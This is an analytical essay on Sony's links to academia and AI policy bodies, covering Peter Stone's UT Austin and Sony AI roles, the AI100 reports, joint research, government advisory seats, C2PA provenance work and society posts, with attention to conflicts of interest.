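Stone was still an active professor six years after Sony appointed him, running a department and helping to teach. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* describes a course meant to make AI comprehensible to people from any field, with video lectures by Fussell, Grauman, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and other faculty members. A university would lose this kind of work if its AI experts left. But without a figure for Stone's hours, outsiders can't tell how much teaching or supervision his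 Sony job has displaced.

Company posts might also change what professors study or are willing to criticise. Disclosure helps readers judge published papers, but it doesn't help with research that a professor decides not to write up or pursue. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, which lists Stone as an author, is mild evidence against this worry because it criticises products similar to some of Sony's. But it is only one paper, and the risk grows as more colleagues hold similar jobs, because a department needs some people with no stake in the industry.

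UT is also an interested party. Fussell called connections of this kind "the mark of a top-tier university" in AI, so UT gains prestige from them whether or not they help it keep anyone. The case for Stone's arrangement is still fairly strong. UT has kept an active teacher and researcher, Sony has gained an experienced scientific leader, and the published notices are clear about who pays him. The case would be stronger if UT released the conditions of its approval.

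### How AI100 works

Stone's other public role is in the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford University runs. In 2008–09, Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, took part in a panel that the field's main scientific society organised on the long-term future of AI. According to AI100, the panel's questions were too large for a single study, so Horvitz proposed a study lasting a century. Stanford accepted in 2014, and Horvitz and his wife endowed the project.

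A Standing Committee of experts from computer science, ethics, economics and other fields oversees AI100 and decides what each report covers. Every five years it recruits a new Study Panel to write the report. Recent panels have answered the same questions so that readers can compare the answers over time. Committee members also rotate, which limits how long any one person can steer the project.

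Stone chaired the first Study Panel, whose 17 members published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) explains that the panel examined eight areas of city life that AI was beginning to affect, including transport, health care, education and employment. The panel hoped to start a wider conversation about how society should shape the technology. Barbara Grosz of Harvard first chaired the Standing Committee. Stone later chaired it, including when the second report appeared in 2021, and McIlraith, of the University of Toronto, chairs it now.

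Stone had no job at Sony in 2016, but he had ties to industry as president of Cogitai, which Sony invested in that year. The overlap with Sony was greater in 2021. Stone was then leading Sony AI in America while chairing the committee that oversaw the report, and Hiroaki Kitano, the first global head of Sony AI, was one of the report's authors.

Stanford runs AI100, Sony did not endow it, and Kitano was one member of a large panel led by Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, so AI100 is not a Sony project. Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI's promises and perils* sums up the 2021 report as a call for attention to everyday uses of AI and to its abuse, a message that does not appear designed to benefit Sony. But AI100's public description of how it works includes no rules on conflicts of interest, such as when a committee member must stand aside.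 AI100 should publish such rules because it recruits so many people from industry.

### The 2016 report ten years on

The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired its panel of 12. Stone led the first panel and has since defended its conclusions, so the new report is a useful check on his judgement and the field's.

In 2016 the panel found no reason to regard AI as an imminent threat to humanity. Nobody had built a machine that could sustain long-term goals of its own, and the panel thought it unlikely that anyone would soon. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the 2026 panel concluded that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". The panel named cybersecurity as an area where powerful systems might cause real harm, and found that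 military AI had gone from speculation to a "transformative force in active conflicts".

The first panel could have been right about the AI of 2016 and still have given poor guidance for the next decade. "Imminent" and "near future" are vague terms, but a reader in 2016 would probably have concluded that the subject could wait. By 2026, a panel of the same study was taking it seriously. That panel concluded that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the panel's warning that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it".

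The two panels addressed different problems in regulation. The first argued against regulating AI in general, because the term has no clear definition and the risks of a driverless car have little in common with those of a medical program. It wanted governments to acquire technical expertise and deal with each area separately. The 2026 panel described governance as fragmented, with little agreement between countries and a growing emphasis on national security. The earlier advice could still be right, since a government can regulate cars and medicine separately and still agree with other governments on common rules. But it doesn't account for general-purpose systems, which barely existed in 2016. A system that writes software, gives medical advice and finds security flaws does not belong to any one area.

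The broad public conversation that the first panel hoped for has also largely failed to happen. The 2026 panel found that AI now affects billions of people, but that the public has had little say in how companies develop and use it.

In June 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, asked Stone whether his views on jobs and the economy had changed. He told ACM (2025) that some details might have, but that most of the 2016 report "still holds up" in qualitative terms. He cited its forecast that AI would "replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term" and create new kinds of work that are hard to imagine in advance. He also stood by the view that AI was highly unlikely to replace all human jobs within a generation, though it would gradually enter almost every sector.

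The statistics partly support him. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found no large job losses in economy-wide data, but employment among young software developers was nearly 20% lower than in 2024. If companies keep experienced developers but stop hiring beginners, the first panel's distinction between tasks and jobs offers beginners little reassurance. AI can take over the simple tasks that used to justify hiring them, so jobs can disappear without anyone being dismissed.

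AI may not be the only cause. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that the US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and that two studies found hiring in occupations exposed to AI was already falling between those two events. Remote work may also have made beginners less attractive to employers, because they learn less on the job when they rarely meet their colleagues. When Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors adjusted their study of entry-level work for such factors, the declines became notable only in 2024. That weakens the case that AI caused the earlier fall, but AI may still have caused the more recent one.

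Stone also told ACM that each sector of the economy would need most or all of the time until 2035 to make full use of the generative models that existed in 2025. This is compatible with the 2026 panel's finding that investment in data centres and chips has outgrown earlier booms, but the returns do not yet show up in national statistics or company results.

Slow returns support Stone's view less than they seem to, because his forecast for 2035 was about the models of 2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones. The 2026 panel found AI already transforming software development, mathematics and the creative industries, all of which people had thought were beyond it. The first panel had considered the fear that machines would soon take over work requiring thought and judgement, and called a sudden takeover "highly unlikely". That forecast could still prove correct, since a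 generation from 2016 runs to about 2040, but it looks much less safe than when Stone's panel made it.

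## Research partners, advisory seats and industry groups

Sony AI's ethics researchers have looser ties to universities than Stone does. They write papers with academics, which commits neither side to anything further. Most of the other outside roles belong either to other Sony Group companies or to individual executives, who advise governments or help run scientific societies.

### Joint research

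Alice Xiang's publication list on Sony AI's website has 23 entries from 2021 to 2026, a few of which are versions of the same work. Asterisks apparently mark co-authors who do not work at Sony AI now, and 19 entries have at least one. This makes the team look more dependent on universities than it is, because some asterisks mark former Sony AI staff or Xiang's former colleagues at PAI. The asterisks are also inconsistent, since Kathleen Pine has one on a 2024 paper but not on a related 2025 paper.

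The academics include Mateja Jamnik of Cambridge, who worked with the team on narrowing gaps in a model's performance between groups when people's group membership is unknown. Yuta Nakashima of Osaka University worked on removing social bias from collections of captioned images, and Allison Koenecke of Cornell worked on how to document speech recordings used to train AI.

*A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), based on interviews with 30 dataset builders, gives some idea of how Sony AI and its university partners share the work. Dora Zhao, who used to work at Sony AI, is the first of its eight authors and Xiang is the last. In computer science the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has supervised it, so Sony AI probably led the study. Pine and Shawn Walker of Arizona State University are listed between them, and the order doesn't show what they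 contributed. University partners are useful in a study like this because dataset builders at other companies may talk more freely to an academic than to Sony. Several of the same people went on to write the 2025 paper on training data for very large models.

Sony AI also has at least one standing partnership, with the audio laboratory of Télécom Paris, a French engineering school. The school lists Sony AI as a partner but names no project, funding amount or result. Any contract may be with Sony Research, because Sony AI is now a division of that company, according to the World Economic Forum's profile of Sony AI's president, Michael Spranger.

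### Advice to governments

Singapore set up its Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data in 2018. The council advises the government on ethical and policy questions about companies' use of data-driven technology, and gives businesses general guidance on limiting harm to consumers. IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator, lists eleven original members in *Council Members of the Advisory Council on the Ethical use of AI*, including executives from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba. Hiroaki Kitano was not among them, but he had joined by March 2022, when the communications minister reappointed him for three years. Sony AI (2022) announced the reappointment and described him as its chief executive.

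The council's first job was to comment on a draft framework for companies that use AI, which Singapore's data protection commission had written before the council existed. Biometric Update's *Singapore Advisory Council calls for broader consultation for AI governance* reports that members discussed the draft at their first meeting and asked for wider consultation. Kitano joined later and had no part in that stage. He may have influenced later advice, but nothing public connects any of it to him or to Sony. His term was due to end in 2025, and neither Sony nor Singapore seems to have announced another. The National AI Council, which the Singapore government set up in February 2026 and the prime minister chairs, is a separate body.

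Kitano has been closer to the centre of government in Japan. He was one of three members, including the chair, of a council that advised on carrying out the national AI strategy. The AI Strategy Council replaced it with eight members, of whom Kitano was the only one from a large corporate group. The Cabinet Office's *AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿* gives his post as chief executive of Sony Research. All eight also joined a later 16-member panel, for which the Cabinet Office lists him as Sony Group's Chief Technology Fellow.

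These bodies could affect policy. According to *新たなＡＩの検討体制*, a one-page outline from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the government planned to use the eight-member council's conclusions in its innovation strategy, its main economic plan and international rule-making. Sony's interests in the outcome are mixed because it develops AI and also owns music and films that other developers would like to use as training data. The membership lists don't show what Kitano argued for, including on training data, or whether he helped Sony.

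He was also vice-chair of a Cabinet Office council on principles for a human-centred AI society. In 2023 the Cabinet Office listed him on the council as both president of Sony CSL and head of an AI task force at Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. The council drafted the national principles that Japan adopted in March 2019, six months after Sony issued its own guidelines. Both documents cover privacy, fairness and transparency, as did most AI policies of the time, so the overlap is poor evidence that Sony influenced the national principles.

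Sony's AI Ethics Office presented its work to the same council, probably while Kitano was vice-chair. The slides, which Sony prepared no earlier than 2022, list four aims: a competitive advantage from responsible AI, lower risk, products that take everyone into account, and global leadership in AI ethics. As an example of useful AI, they describe a trial in Rome in which Sony's image sensors with built-in AI spotted free parking spaces so that drivers would spend less time looking for one. The trial also tried to improve public transport and protect pedestrians. The council was hearing a favourable account of Sony from Sony's own staff, probably with a Sony executive as its second-ranking member, though companies often explain their practices to expert groups and there is nothing improper in that.

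Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications runs a separate conference on the "AI network society". Kitano was a member when he headed Sony CSL, according to the ministry's undated list, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員*. By June 2023 the ministry listed Xiang in his place, as head of Sony Group's AI Ethics Office. By December 2024 it listed Imada, the office's new head. He was still a member in November 2025, by which time his unit had become the AI Governance Office. He is probably the Toshikazu Imada of Sony Group who spoke about AI governance in business to a study group of the Japan Deep Learning Association, according to JDLA (2021).

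There is evidence that the government influenced Sony here. The ministry's AI development guidelines, which the conference drafted in 2017, were among the four outside sources for Sony's own. If Kitano was already a member then, Sony later borrowed from a text he had helped to write, but the list is undated, so it doesn't show whether he was.

### Industry groups and a standard for cameras

The Sony Group's entry in JEITA's 2022 collection of AI policies is a single page listing the headings of its guidelines and where to find them. Several neighbouring entries are more informative. Fujitsu's describes a committee of outside experts whose conclusions go to its board of directors, and Panasonic's describes an ethics committee that checks for risks where products are developed. Sony's entry understates what the company was doing because it leaves out Sony's own committee and product assessments.

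The guidelines also appear in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, under the title *Sony Group AI Ethics Guidelines*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warns that the entries are "not vetted or endorsed" by it or its members, so the listing is not evidence of the guidelines' quality. Nobody has submitted an example of the guidelines in use.

Sony Group was one of more than 50 "founding members and collaborators", along with PAI and UT Austin, when IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 to promote open AI models, tools and research. Kitano, then Sony's chief technology officer, said the company looked forward to working on models, data and guidelines. The alliance had grown to more than 200 organisations by 2026, but Sony does not appear to have publicised any work for it.

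Sony's participation in the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which sets a technical standard for recording where pictures, video and sound come from, has produced much more. The member is Sony Corporation, the group's electronics business, which took the parent's old name in 2021. It joined the steering committee in March 2022, according to C2PA's *Industry Leaders Advancing Digital Media Transparency and Global Adoption of Content Provenance* (2022). The committee's other members were Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft, Truepic and Twitter.

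The standard relies on digital signatures. When someone takes a photograph, the camera computes a short code, called a hash, from the image. Changing even one pixel would produce a different hash. The camera puts the hash in a record, with details such as the time and the camera model, and signs the record with a secret key. A picture editor's software can use the matching public key to confirm the signature, then recompute the hash and compare it with the recorded one. If the two differ, someone has altered the picture. Editing programs that support the standard add their own signed records, so a newspaper can trace the changes back to the camera.

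A valid signature doesn't prove the scene was real, because someone could photograph a fake on a screen. Sony therefore checks for depth as well, since a screen is flat. In October 2025 Sony Electronics (2025) extended its system to video on five cameras, one of which, a camcorder, cannot record depth. It had tested the video system with the BBC's research department. News organisations must buy a licence for each camera and renew it every year. A picture with no signature may be genuine, since most cameras don't add one and photographers can choose not to.

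After testing its technology for photographs with the Associated Press, Sony Electronics (2023) said that through the committee "we have helped set the current industry standard". C2PA had already released version 1.0 when Sony joined, so Sony can only have helped with later versions, and its specific contributions are not public. Its cameras are better evidence of its contribution, because they made the standard available to photojournalists, which a committee seat alone would not do. None of these announcements mentions Sony AI, so the credit belongs to the electronics business.

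### Posts in scientific societies

RoboCup is an international robotics competition, best known for robot football, in which research groups test how well machines perceive, plan and cooperate. Kitano was the founding president of the RoboCup Federation, according to the OECD's expert profile *Hiroaki Kitano*. Stone took up robot football as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. RoboCup's *Robots are coming for all of our sports* (2019) shows that he was the federation's president by August 2019. The Sony Group announced Sony AI about three months later.

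Two years later, Stone's article *RoboCup and Its Role in the History and Future of AI* described Kitano and two other Japanese founders, Minoru Asada and Itsuki Noda, as his colleagues at Sony AI. Stone wrote it for Sony AI's website and signed it with his Sony title. He was also chairing that year's competition, which the pandemic had forced online. RoboCup seems to have helped Sony AI more than Sony AI has helped RoboCup, by bringing together people who later worked at the company. Kitano and Stone are still trustees, but RoboCup lists Kitano under the Systems Biology Institute and Stone under UT Austin.

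Xiang was one of four general chairs of the 2022 Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which took place online and in Seoul (ACM FAccT, 2022). FAccT is a leading venue for her team's research, and the team published papers there in 2023 and 2024. She has also served on the steering committee, which approves locations, senior organisers and rule changes. None of those duties involves choosing papers, so the committee seat gave her no obvious way to favour her team's work.

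Kitano and Stone were both on the panel that produced a 2025 report on the future of AI research for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), 24 experienced researchers worked on it from summer 2024 to spring 2025 under Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, and drew on comments from other researchers. The report covers 17 topics. AAAI (2025) lists Kitano under Sony Research and Stone under both UT Austin and Sony AI. When Stone joined a video discussion of the report soon afterwards, AIhub listed only his university, so these affiliations evidently don't reliably show whom a person is acting for.

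### When personal service counts as the company's

ACM FAccT states that members of its steering committee "act in an individual capacity" and do not represent their employers or funders, so Xiang does not speak for Sony there. But Sony pays her salary, probably allows her the time, and benefits from what she learns and whom she meets. A loose definition of Sony's participation would include any outside work by its employees, which would leave the term with very little meaning.

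Job changes help show whether a seat belongs to Sony or to the person holding it. Sony kept its seat at the communications ministry's conference when its representatives changed, and the last two known holders both headed the office that runs Sony's AI ethics programme. That counts as company participation, even though the ministry lists individuals. Kitano remained on the AI strategy bodies as he moved from Sony CSL to Sony Research to the Sony Group, so the government seems to have wanted him in particular. Stone's RoboCup presidency was also personal, because he held it before he joined Sony AI. The Singapore seat is harder to classify. The minister chose Kitano for his expertise, but he stayed at Sony throughout the term, and it is not known whether anyone from Sony succeeded him.

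Sometimes a company makes clear that a person is acting on its behalf, as when Sony CSL named Kitano as Sony's representative at PAI. Sponsorship is also plainly the company's own participation, regardless of who attends the event. Sony's *NeurIPS 2022* (2022) advertises its "Diamond" sponsorship of one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

Sony has used a broader definition when describing its ethics work. In the older slides on the communications ministry's website, it lists the human-centred AI council and the three-person strategy council under "external collaboration", along with the OECD, Keidanren and a pandemic group at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. Kitano was the only Sony executive on the strategy council. A company that takes credit for such a seat should be willing to explain what its executive argued for there.

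Scientific societies rely on volunteers and would lose many of them if employers had to answer for everything those volunteers did. Disclosure is more practical, and FAccT already requires a statement from each committee member. Xiang discloses only that Sony Group and Sony AI employ her. Another member discloses that they worked full-time for Sony AI from 2022 to 2024 and are still a paid consultant to it. Both may act independently, but a reader has to go through the statements one by one to find out that Sony has paid two people on the same committee. FAccT could fix this by publishing how many members each company pays.
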